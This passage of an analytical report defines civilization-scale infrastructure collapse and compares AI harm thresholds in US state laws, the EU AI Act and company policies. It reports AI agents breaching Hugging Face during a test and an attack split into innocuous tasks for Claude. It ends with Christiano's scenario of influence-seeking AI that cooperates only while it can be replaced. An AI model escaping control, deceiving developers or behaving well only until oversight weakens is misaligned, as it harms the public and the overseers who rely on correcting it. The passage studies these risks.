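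Across the ten futures, the active share ranged from 38 to 100 percent. Seven collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed because the researchers had set their resource use and risk of disaster to zero. In the futures that did collapse, the rate of resource use and the fraction recovered afterward generally had the largest effects on the results, except in a future called Sword of Damocles, where random disasters mattered most. Small changes near certain values of resource use or recovery could greatly change how long civilization stayed active.

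The researchers chose most of these values to fit the story of each future rather than deriving them from observations. The model is therefore useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but it can't forecast how often a real civilization would collapse. Its equations also restore some resources after every collapse, so it can't produce a permanent one or test whether recovery would happen.

Two other features make the model less suitable for judging recovery than it may appear. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, because technology in the model doesn't help anyone find resources or rebuild. Every recovery also restores the same amount, so the fifth is as easy as the first, whereas the depletion argument predicts that later recoveries should be harder.

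The outcome depends on that second rule. Suppose each Ouroboros recovery restored 35 percent of the previous stock instead of the original amount. The active periods would then last about 615, 215, 75 and 26 years, and would keep shrinking. Even if the cycle continued forever, they would total less than 950 years. No single collapse would be final, but the civilization would eventually have almost no active time left. Which rule is closer to reality depends on how far a rebuilt society could run on rivers, sunlight and scrap.

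### What counts as having recovered

Some of the disagreement is about facts that people could in principle find out, such as how much shallow coal is left, how much steel a region could make with charcoal, which countries could keep machine tools working without imports, and how much a trained reader can learn from a manual without a teacher. Nobody has a good way to answer other factual questions in advance, such as whether industrialization would happen again.

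The rest of the disagreement is about what has to come back, and the sources use very different standards.

| Source | What has to return |
|---|---|
| Riris and colleagues | A population no longer significantly below its growth trend |
| Blanco and colleagues | Any stock of resources above zero |
| A Happier World | The ability to make most industrial technology |
| Jehn | The development level of today's wealthiest countries |
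| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Enough capacity for a viable human future, whatever its institutions |

Suppose that 2,000 years after a collapse, 500 million people live in peaceful farming states with printing, vaccines and a few hydroelectric towns, and that fuel shortages stop them from developing further. Davies would say that civilization had revived but advanced technological civilization had not. They might have recovered long ago by the population standard, but they would not yet have recovered by Jehn's. Whether this is a recovery depends on how much technology a good human future needs, which better data on coal wouldn't settle. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling other planets will probably call it a permanent loss, and someone who mainly wants people to live long and decent lives may not.

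Politics can cause the same problem even at a higher level of technology. In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield writes that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse for future progress than today's. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything under a dictatorship, humanity would have recovered only if they had a realistic way to change their government.

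## Can the four criteria be combined into one definition?

Any one of the four criteria alone would count events that aren't collapses. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached dozens of countries without causing any of them to collapse, and a small town can disappear permanently while its country continues to function. A definition of collapse therefore has to combine the criteria. It could add them into a score, require all of them to hold, or treat one as decisive and the others as its causes.

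### Bombed cities, a ghost town and a broken grid

Europe and Japan both rebuilt after the Second World War, which caused wider and longer-lasting destruction than any blackout has. Allied bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and left about 40 percent of their people homeless. Bombing and ground fighting wrecked cities, railways and bridges across much of Europe, and in May 1945 Germany lost its central government.

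The economists Davis and Weinstein used the bombing of Japan to test whether a big enough shock can leave a city stuck in a new state, as overfishing seems to have done to fish populations in the Great Lakes. They studied 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found no sign of this. A typical city regained its population, its share of the country's manufacturing and even the industries it had before. This is strong evidence about cities but weaker evidence about countries, because many Japanese cities, including Kyoto, had escaped serious damage. Smaller areas didn't always recover as fully. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes modest inequalities between Tokyo neighbourhoods that lasted for decades after the firebombing, although the city as a whole recovered.

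Western Europe also had help from the United States, whose factories were undamaged. Historians disagree about how much difference it made. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, concludes that this American aid programme had positive but modest direct effects on growth, and perhaps larger ones through the policy changes it encouraged. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* cites an argument by Borchardt and Buchheim that imported raw materials sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing, and a reply by Eichengreen and Uzan that most such effects were probably temporary. Even if the average effect was modest, aid could still have been essential to some factories, because one shipment of cotton can restart a mill that lacks nothing else. Whatever the size of the effect, Western Europe could rebuild using its own capacity or that of the United States.

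Pripyat's loss was much smaller, but for practical purposes it is permanent. The Soviet Union founded the town in 1970 for workers at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, and about 49,000 people lived there in 1986. The authorities evacuated them the day after the disaster and built a new town, Slavutych, to replace Pripyat. Forty years later, nobody lives in Pripyat. But the Soviet state could still move and rehouse a whole town's population.

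Suppose the world lost 90 percent of its grid overnight, which has never happened, but kept its engineers and factories. Most of the factories would have no power, so a lot would depend on where the surviving tenth was. Suppose also that people could direct its output to water pumps, food stores and transformer plants, and that essential functions needed 20 percent of the old supply.

If the working supply doubled every six months, it would reach 20 percent after half a year, when the world's food reserves would be running low, and the whole grid would be back after about 20 months. If it doubled only once a year, it would take a year to reach 20 percent and more than three years to recover fully. These growth rates are invented, and farmers would still produce some food in the meantime, so the dates are only a rough guide. But with the same initial damage and the same engineers, the speed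 of recovery makes the difference between a terrible year and a possible collapse.

### Adding up a score

Adding up scores on the four criteria is a flawed test of civilizational collapse because it can give the loss of one city the same total as a worldwide collapse. Suppose an analyst scores every failure from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Pripyat gets 0 for breadth and 5 for everything else, a total of 15. A worldwide collapse that ends after 200 years gets 5 for breadth, duration and loss of restart capacity and 0 for irreversibility, which is also 15.

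Giving breadth double weight would raise the worldwide collapse to 20 and leave Pripyat at 15, but it would also give a six-hour worldwide blackout 10 points for breadth alone. Puerto Rico's 11-month failure would score only 8, with perhaps 1 for breadth and 3 each for duration and restart capacity. Other weights would cause other problems, because any sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another.

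Multiplying the scores avoids this, since Pripyat's zero for breadth makes its product zero. But the 200-year collapse also gets zero, because it eventually ended.

### Requiring all of them

Cumming and Peterson require all four of their own conditions, so an event that meets only three is not a collapse. The same rule would rightly exclude Pripyat, Puerto Rico and postwar Europe, each of which fails at least one of the four criteria here. But because it would count only unrecoverable collapses, it would also exclude the fall of the Western Roman Empire, at least if the return of large organized states to Europe counts as recovery.

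Leaving out irreversibility solves that problem, but the definition then includes another doubtful case. A worldwide failure could last for decades and be impossible to repair, while societies adapted by rationing and by farming without machinery. Many people would die and the survivors would be much poorer, but they would still have courts, schools and elections. The failure would meet the criteria of breadth, duration and restart capacity, yet these societies would have kept much of what makes them what they are. Those three criteria describe the infrastructure, and a society can sometimes reorganize around the loss of that infrastructure.

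A checklist also doesn't show how the criteria affect one another. For example, restart capacity may disappear while someone waits for separate proof that the failure is long-lasting.

### One decisive criterion

Loss of restart capacity is the best candidate for a decisive criterion. Breadth and duration matter largely because wider and longer failures reduce the capacity to restart. This criterion explains why postwar Europe recovered from far more damage than it would take to black out a continent, and why Puerto Rico survived with little restart capacity of its own.

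But the criterion needs two changes. First, it should depend on whether people can restore essential functions before their buffers run out, because the slower world in the thought experiment has engineers and factories and would eventually repair its entire grid, but people might starve first. Second, the definition should keep breadth as a measure of scale, because Pripyat has lost all its restart capacity but is only one town.

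With those changes, the loss is necessary for an infrastructure failure to cause a collapse. If people restore essential functions in time, it is hard to see how the failure could bring down their society. The loss still isn't sufficient, as the society that learns to farm without machinery shows.

| Case | Breadth | Duration | Restart capacity | Irreversible? | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
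| AWS, 2025 | Online services in many countries | About 14.5 hours | Kept | No | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Dozens of countries, few functions for long | Mostly hours or days | Kept | No | No |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Two countries, most functions | Under a day | Kept, with outside help | No | No |
| Texas, 2021 | Much of one state | Several days | Kept | No | No |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | One island, nearly all functions | 11 months | Largely borrowed | No | No |
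| Cuba, 2026 | One country, repeatedly | Shortage continues | Weak, short of fuel | No sign of it | No |
| North Korea, 1990s | One country | Years | Weak, with food aid | No | No, the state survived |
| Pripyat, 1986 | One town | 40 years so far | None left in the town | In practice, yes | Only of the town |
| Europe and Japan, 1945 | Much of Europe, and Japan | Years | Kept, with outside help | No | No, though Germany lost its state |
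| Western Roman Empire | Much of Europe and North Africa | Centuries | Lost | The empire yes, large states no | Yes, regional |
| Classic Maya | One region | Centuries | Lost | Many cities yes, the Maya people no | Regional, but disputed |
| Repaired $12 trillion outage (imagined) | Worldwide, two sectors | Months | Kept | No | No |
| 90 percent grid loss, fast repair (imagined) | Worldwide | About 20 months | Kept, just in time | No | Probably not |
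| 90 percent grid loss, slow repair (imagined) | Worldwide | Over three years | Kept, perhaps too slow | Unknown | Possibly |
| Worldwide failure lasting 200 years (imagined) | Worldwide | 200 years | Lost | No | Yes, civilization-scale |

The restart column fits the verdicts better than the others, but "restart" applies only loosely to the ancient entries. Rome had no grid to restart, so "lost" means that nobody in the west could rebuild the taxes, armies and administration that had held the empire together. Every worldwide collapse in the table is imagined, so while the table can show whether a definition gives sensible answers, it can't show how likely a civilization-scale failure is.

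### Two lines instead of one

Cumming and Peterson cite one group of ecologists that includes irreversibility in its definition of ecosystem collapse, and they add that past collapses have often had irreversible consequences for people. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether irreversibility belongs in the definition, since even a short blackout can kill people, which is also irreversible. What matters here is whether a society's organization and capacities can come back.

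Defining collapse as irreversible would have odd results. If infrastructure failed worldwide and industrial society returned after 200 years, the failure wouldn't count as a collapse, even though about eight generations had lived without industrial society. People living through the failure couldn't have called it a collapse either, because nobody could have shown that recovery was impossible.

It makes more sense to draw two lines, one between an outage and a collapse and another between a recoverable collapse and an unrecoverable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports this by treating duration and recoverability as different aspects of a collapse. It also rejects a single scale of damage with existential catastrophe at the top. Two equally damaging catastrophes could lead to very different futures if only one leaves knowledge, coordination and the means of rebuilding intact. So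 an unrecoverable collapse doesn't necessarily do more damage than a recoverable one.

Combining the criteria could also distort estimates of risk. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) estimate a one in ten chance that a civilizational collapse becomes an existential catastrophe. They give reasons, such as depleted fuels and the vulnerability of small populations, but no calculation, so the figure is a judgement. If it is right, treating every collapse as existential would overstate that part of the risk tenfold.

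Most people would want to know whether their grandchildren were likely to have hospitals, as well as whether civilization could ever recover from the collapse. For someone who cares only about humanity's very long-term future, whether it could recover may be the only important question.

### Whether the line needs a number

A blackout can become a collapse even though nobody could name the day on which it does. If day 200 isn't a collapse, it seems odd to say that day 201 is, and the same applies to every later day. But this reasoning doesn't rule out collapse, because it would also show that nobody ever grows old. Philosophers disagree about whether a word like "old" has an exact boundary that nobody can find or no exact boundary at all. People still use such words successfully because there are clear cases on both sides.

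Vagueness in the word "collapse" is different from ignorance about whether a society will recover. A month into a worldwide blackout, people might not know whether the engineers would succeed, however precisely "collapse" was defined. There could even be an exact point below which repairs were bound to fail without outside help. In the toy model of repair, that point is reached when 20 percent of infrastructure is working. A society that started at 21 percent would climb to about 24 percent after 10 units of time, and one that started at 19 percent would slip to about 17 percent. The two would look much alike for a long time, even though only one was recovering.

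The argument for numerical thresholds is that without them, people can decide what counts as a collapse after seeing the result. Cumming and Peterson, who favour such thresholds, cite South Africa's Kruger National Park, where managers use "thresholds of potential concern" to decide when to step in. Such a threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens at that exact value, because it commits people to act while there is still time.

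But no single number suits every function or society. People might survive an 80 percent cut in electricity, but the same cut in drinking water could kill them within days. Cumming and Peterson accept that the right values depend on context. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes no universal threshold for collapse. It recommends that analysts identify the functions that matter, measure their loss and specify what counts as enough restoration.

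These positions are compatible. The definition does not need a number, and governments can still set thresholds for their own water, food and power before anything fails. Analysts can then check whether moving a threshold changes the verdict. Whether the threshold is a 50 percent or an 80 percent loss of government functions, Chile's one-day blackout would not be a collapse and the end of Roman rule in the west would be. If small changes to the threshold keep changing the verdict, analysts should report that the case is borderline.

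### Grading severity

A graded scale would replace the single dividing line with several levels, but existing scales mostly measure something other than collapse. Turchin and Denkenberger propose six colours, from white for theoretical risks to purple for immediate danger, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids. The colour depends mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years, and each colour corresponds to a level of preventive effort. They use wide probability bands because small differences rarely change what people should do. An asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same preparations as one with a 25 percent chance.

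This is a reasonable way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but it can't grade a failure that has already begun. An extended version comes closer to the two lines, because it lists civilization collapse separately from both human extinction and catastrophes with more than a billion victims. But it describes collapse as leaving only a small group of survivors, so a worldwide breakdown of states and industry that billions of people survived would not clearly fit any of its categories. Turchin and Denkenberger note that there is little agreement on what a civilizational collapse requires.

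In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The infrastructure examples for the five levels are, in order, a localized power outage, a city without power, several towns without services, several cities without power, and "multiple countries without power". None of them specifies a duration. The Iberian blackout matches the example for the highest level because it left two countries without power, even though most people had electricity again by the next morning.

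The same level covers more than a million deaths and financial losses of $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the top level within five years if current practices continued. Because these estimates cover several kinds of very serious harm, they don't give the chance of a collapse.

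It helps to keep severity and persistence separate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this for cases in which people lose control of an AI system. It plots 12 scenarios by how badly people are affected and how hard the harm is to stop, then divides them into three degrees whose boundaries it describes as inexact. But it uses economic impact as a stand-in for both measures, so the two may not be very independent in practice. The middle degree covers great damage that people can still contain, and the highest covers events as severe and permanent as extinction. A permanent collapse with many survivors doesn't fit well into either.

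### A working definition

An infrastructure failure is civilization-scale if, across most of the world, people can't restore essential functions before their buffers run out, even with the outside help they get, and their societies quickly lose much of their organization and don't regain it for at least a generation. If those societies also have no realistic way to regain it, the collapse is unrecoverable.

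The loss of timely restart capacity is the most important condition in this definition. Breadth sets the scale, and the length of the outage matters relative to people's stored supplies. The final condition, on organization, excludes societies that lose their infrastructure but adapt. "Most of the world" and "much of their organization" are deliberately vague, and a generation is a convention borrowed from Cumming and Peterson.

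People could measure part of this while a crisis was under way. For each essential function, let *B* be the number of days its buffer will last at the current rate of use, and let *R* be the number of days engineers expect to need to restore it. The margin is then

*M* = *B* − *R*.

Suppose a city has food for 20 days (*B*) and its engineers expect to restore supply in 15 (*R*), so the margin is five days. A week later, the city has food for 13 days. If repairs are on schedule, *R* has fallen to eight and the margin is still five. If the engineers still expect to need 15 days, the margin is now minus two. Rationing and deliveries raise *B*, while extra crews and spare parts lower *R*. A margin that kept shrinking in many cities and countries at once would be a much better warning sign than the number of people without power.

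Engineers would have to estimate *R*, and in a worldwide failure they would have no record of similar repairs. They could at least track how many black starts succeeded, how many spare transformers remained and how many repair workers still came to work. Officials could report whether courts were sitting, wages were being paid and local offices were following instructions from the capital.

The weakest point of the definition is the step from unmet needs to lost organization. Nobody knows how much hunger, cold and disorder a modern society can take before it loses its organization, and the limit probably depends as much on its politics as on its stocks. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918 amid hunger and disorder, while North Korea's government survived the famine of the 1990s. Two countries could both have a margin of minus 60 days for food, yet only one might lose its government.

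## The harm thresholds in AI laws and company policies

AI laws set their harm thresholds much lower than societal collapse, because it can take a generation to tell whether a society has collapsed, and a company whose AI model has caused an accident can't wait that long. The thresholds are mostly based on deaths, injuries and damaged property, which investigators can establish fairly soon. Some companies' safety policies set higher thresholds, but these are still well below collapse.

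### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing over $1 billion in property loss or damage.

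All the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, for a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same figures and covers the same three kinds of conduct in the version the state Senate passed. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

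Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the New York act's original threshold for "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Legislators then amended the act to use California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

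These thresholds are as arbitrary as the ones researchers use for global catastrophes, since 50 deaths are not meaningfully different from 49. They are also far smaller. Bostrom and Cirkovic count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as a clear global catastrophe. That is 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 deaths and 10,000 times its threshold of $1 billion in damage.

The shared definition doesn't mention infrastructure, but an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did. It covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a single cyberattack or a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

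Under the current definition, an unsupervised model that attacked a power grid would qualify if it did enough damage, but a model that caused the same damage by mistake probably would not. Suppose a grid operator lets a frontier model schedule its power stations, and the model misreads a forecast and causes a blackout that kills 60 people. The model hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, attacked anything or escaped control, so the deaths fall outside the definition, even though errors like this often cause infrastructure failures.

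Companies must report "critical safety incidents", which can be much smaller than catastrophes. In the Illinois text, these include a loss of control that injures one person. They also include cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But companies may not have to report a model that escapes without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone.

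That gap mattered soon afterwards, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on its models, which had acted unexpectedly during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in the European Union but that future ones may not be.

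### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has no minimum number of deaths above one. Its definition of a serious incident, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
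- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An ordinary malfunction is enough, so the scheduling error that killed 60 people would meet this definition. The word "indirectly" could also extend it to cascading failures. If an AI fault stopped a city's pumps and a hospital patient died because the water ran out, the death could count.

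One of the two groups of companies covered by the definition is providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used to run critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, these companies have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days to report a death, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. Few other provisions of the act depend on how many countries are affected.

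These duties do not yet apply to AI in critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law that delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems in listed areas of use, which include critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

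Even then, some infrastructure cases may never reach the AI regulators. For systems in those listed areas, the AI Act requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on it. The provider would report other incidents to a different authority under those laws.

### What the Commission means by "irreversible"

The European Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on how companies should report serious incidents, and it published a draft for consultation that September. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "serious" broadly. A disruption might be serious because it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities, so nearly any large blackout would qualify.

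The second condition, irreversibility, excludes most of them. The draft lists several things that count towards it:

- people have to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the disruption has destroyed specialized equipment that isn't readily available
- water, soil or air is contaminated
- essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them
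- a critical point such as a power substation is out of action and would take years to repair or replace
- a satellite is lost and would typically take years to replace

Most of these losses are reversible by the standard used for unrecoverable collapse, since a utility that loses a large transformer can eventually get another. The Commission's definition of "irreversible" is closer to a local loss of restart capacity, because it depends largely on whether people have the equipment and information to restore what they lost. That definition is therefore more relevant to collapse than the American thresholds, although the loss of a single substation could meet it.

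Under this wording, a small failure may meet the infrastructure test when a much larger one does not. The Iberian blackout cut off power to about sixty million people, but it would not have met the test if an AI system had caused it, because almost everything worked again the next day. A single death caused by the blackout would have made it reportable anyway. An AI fault that wrecked one substation serving a few thousand people might meet the test.

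A company often won't know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Two days after Hurricane Maria, nobody could have known that restoring Puerto Rico's power would take 11 months. Under the draft, a company in doubt should submit an initial report and complete it later, so in practice a disruption that might be irreversible is enough to start the reporting process.

### The Code of Practice and company policies

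The other group with reporting duties is companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their duties began in August 2025. Many follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps them show they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm network act legal, says that signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the first report lacks some facts, they have to record what is missing.

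| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, or widespread infringement | 2 days |
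| EU, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption | 2 days |

The Code also specifies which larger risks companies should assess before anything goes wrong, but it sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and the Code lists features that contribute to such a risk, including setting off chain reactions and being difficult or impossible to reverse. These two features are close to breadth and irreversibility, but a risk doesn't need to have every feature on the list.

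Company policies use larger numbers than the state laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy more than once. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a figure.

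Company thresholds are higher than those in the state laws partly because companies use them for a different purpose, which is to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and guard against before releasing a model. The state laws require large developers to publish policies that cover catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a policy that covered only events causing thousands of deaths would leave out harms that the law includes.

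OpenAI also considers whether harm can be undone. One of its criteria for tracking a type of risk closely is that the harm would be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. Either condition is enough to meet this criterion, so a brief disaster that people could fully repair might still qualify.

Even harm at these higher figures would fall far short of collapse. Hurricane Maria's death toll in Puerto Rico was roughly on the scale OpenAI and Anthropic had in mind, and the island's government survived.

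| Threshold | Breadth | Duration | Restart capacity | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: more than 50 people or $1 billion in property | One incident, no minimum area | No minimum | Only as far as damaged property affects it | Not required |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | One person | No minimum | Not considered | Not required |
| EU: infrastructure disruption | No minimum area | No minimum | Considered through hard-to-replace equipment and records | Required, but read loosely |
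| EU Code of Practice: systemic risk | Harm that can spread at scale | No minimum | Not a separate test | One contributing feature |
| OpenAI (2025): thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large total harm, no minimum area | No minimum | Considered only through the chance of a remedy | Either this or immediate harm |
| Anthropic (2023): similar figures | Large total harm, no minimum area | No minimum | Not considered | Not required |
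| Google DeepMind (2025): severe harm | No figure | No minimum | Not a separate test | Not required |

The duration column is the emptiest. None of these thresholds specifies how long people must go without a service.

### Two outages with the same cost

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a regional power grid and cuts power for two days. Nobody dies or is seriously injured. The total loss is $1.1 billion, which is plausible given that Chile's one-day blackout cost an estimated $450 million.

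In one version, the attack burns out transformers, ruins factory equipment and spoils refrigerated goods. Engineers restore power by rerouting it around the damage, so the whole loss is damaged property. In the other, the agent only opens circuit breakers. Crews close them two days later and find nothing broken, so the $1.1 billion is entirely lost sales and output.

The first outage passes the threshold in all three states, but the second probably doesn't. The Illinois text defines property as "tangible or intangible", so deleted data or stolen money might count. Lost sales probably wouldn't, because a shop doesn't usually own sales it hasn't made. California's earlier draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have made it easier to argue that the second outage counts.

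The EU definition also treats the two outages differently. The first would qualify as serious harm to property, for which the draft guidance sets no large minimum sum. It would probably also meet the infrastructure test if the transformers were hard to replace, even though the power was back. The second outage meets neither test because it was fully reversible, but a company that couldn't yet tell that on the second day should still send an initial report. Both outages fall far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's policy.

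Counting only property makes some sense, because the first attack leaves the region with fewer spare transformers and less able to survive another failure, while the second leaves its equipment as it was. But the dollar value of the damage is a poor measure of lost restart capacity. If large transformers cost $10 million each, an attack that destroyed 20 of them would do $200 million in damage, a fifth of the state threshold. A warehouse fire that burned $1.1 billion worth of clothes would exceed that threshold but barely affect anyone's ability to restore power.

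### Why the line is so low

Reporting thresholds are set below the collapse of civilization mainly to give early warning. A duty to report only a collapse would be useless because there might be no authority left to receive the report. The Commission's draft describes the reports as a way for authorities to spot harmful patterns early and correct them. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* similarly says that California's disclosure rules are meant to help governments track and respond to risks.

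A low threshold is also easier to enforce. Investigators can count deaths and value damaged buildings, and a court can decide whether a model contributed to the harm. Nobody could prove within a 72-hour deadline that a society had lost its organization for a generation. The vague phrase about setting back civilization in the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is workable because the act orders officials to assess risks and doesn't fine anyone for missing a deadline.

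Lawmakers can't set the harm threshold at zero either, since regulators would then spend their time reading about trivial faults. The Commission's draft likewise limits reports on fundamental rights to large-scale breaches, so that authorities don't receive a stream of cases that need no action.

These are good reasons for a reporting rule, but they mean that passing the threshold is weak evidence that a failure came close to collapse. The Texas grid failure of 2021 killed at least 246 people, almost five times the number in the state laws. If an AI cyberattack had caused it, it would have met the legal definition of a catastrophe, but Texas would still have had its courts, schools and government the following week.

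### Losses that never become an incident

The more serious objection is that these thresholds can miss harm that builds up gradually. Forty unrelated attacks that each destroy $30 million of equipment do $1.2 billion in damage, but no single incident comes close to $1 billion. The Illinois text doesn't define "single incident", so a court might treat closely linked attacks as one. That would be harder if different models had carried out the attacks in different places over several years.

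Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* makes a similar criticism of the Commission's draft. It uses the example of a cyberattack campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The article argues that the draft wouldn't clearly make the harm reportable, because it came from the combined effect of many tasks. It recommends that the guidance explicitly cover cumulative and systemic harm, including effects that compound across digital networks.

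That would help with repeated attacks, but not when nothing has gone wrong yet. A power company might let its last black-start specialists retire because its software seems to make them unnecessary. The company then loses some of its ability to restart the grid, and it may not find out how much until the grid fails. Until then, nobody is injured, no property is damaged and the lights stay on, so there is nothing to report, even if the threshold is lowered from 50 people to five.

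The Code of Practice does a little to track gradual change. When a company reports a serious incident, it has to include related patterns it noticed while monitoring its model, such as data on near misses. But that requirement applies only after a serious incident, and an AI developer is unlikely to know how many repair crews or spare transformers are left at the power companies its customers serve. Power companies do know, so regulators could get earlier warning by requiring them to report those numbers every year and to practise restarting the grid without their usual software.

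## Which threshold the dispute over AI in infrastructure turns on

Some researchers fear that if enough companies let AI replace the people who know how to restart their systems, an AI failure could bring down civilization. Others expect AI to cause ordinary accidents that people will repair. Both groups can cite the same blackouts and software faults, so writing out the argument for collapse in steps makes it easier to see where they disagree.

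### Six premises

1. Many essential sectors rely on the same AI models, or on models that share data centres, suppliers or weaknesses.
2. One cause can make the AI fail in all of those sectors together.
3. The failure lasts longer than people's buffers of food, water, fuel and other supplies.
4. Restarting the services requires the failed AI, other systems that depend on it, or skills that people have lost.
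5. No unaffected place is left that could send enough help.
6. The lost capacity never returns.

"Fail" here covers AI that stops working and AI that keeps running but gives wrong or harmful instructions.

The first five premises describe a worldwide failure that people can't repair in time. Anyone who concludes that civilization would collapse also has to explain why governments, courts and firms would break down. The sixth premise matters only to someone who claims the collapse would be unrecoverable.

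Evidence for one premise may not support the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about every step from an AI accident to a permanent catastrophe. CrowdStrike's faulty update to ordinary security software roughly met the first two premises but met none of the other four.

Long chains of premises are rarely all true, but these six are more likely to hold together than independent premises would be, because heavy dependence on AI would make most of them more likely. If each premise had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, all six would hold only 1.6 percent of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that the world becomes heavily dependent on AI, in which case each premise has a 90 percent chance, and that otherwise each has a 40 percent chance. Each premise is still 50 percent likely overall, but the chance that all six hold is now about 11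 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree on the probability of each premise and still differ sevenfold on the probability of the conclusion.

### Correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early version of the argument. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slow catastrophe in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Some of those systems might also learn to seek influence because it helped them succeed in training. Eventually, society would reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together.

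The failure might start with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems behave badly because conditions are unlike those in their training. This makes conditions stranger for the other systems, and more of them fail. People then make things worse because they are afraid and the usual incentives have stopped working. This can happen even if sectors don't all use the same model, because the shock and its effects connect the failures.

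Christiano also described how losing restart capacity could itself cause the failure. While people can still replace AI systems, a system that seeks influence does best by behaving well. Once people couldn't recover from a large failure, the system would have less reason to cooperate.

The second mechanism works only if AI systems have their own goals and pursue them strategically, which is a much bigger assumption than that software will fail in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who doubts that AI will seek influence can still take the first mechanism seriously, because it is closer to an ordinary cascade.

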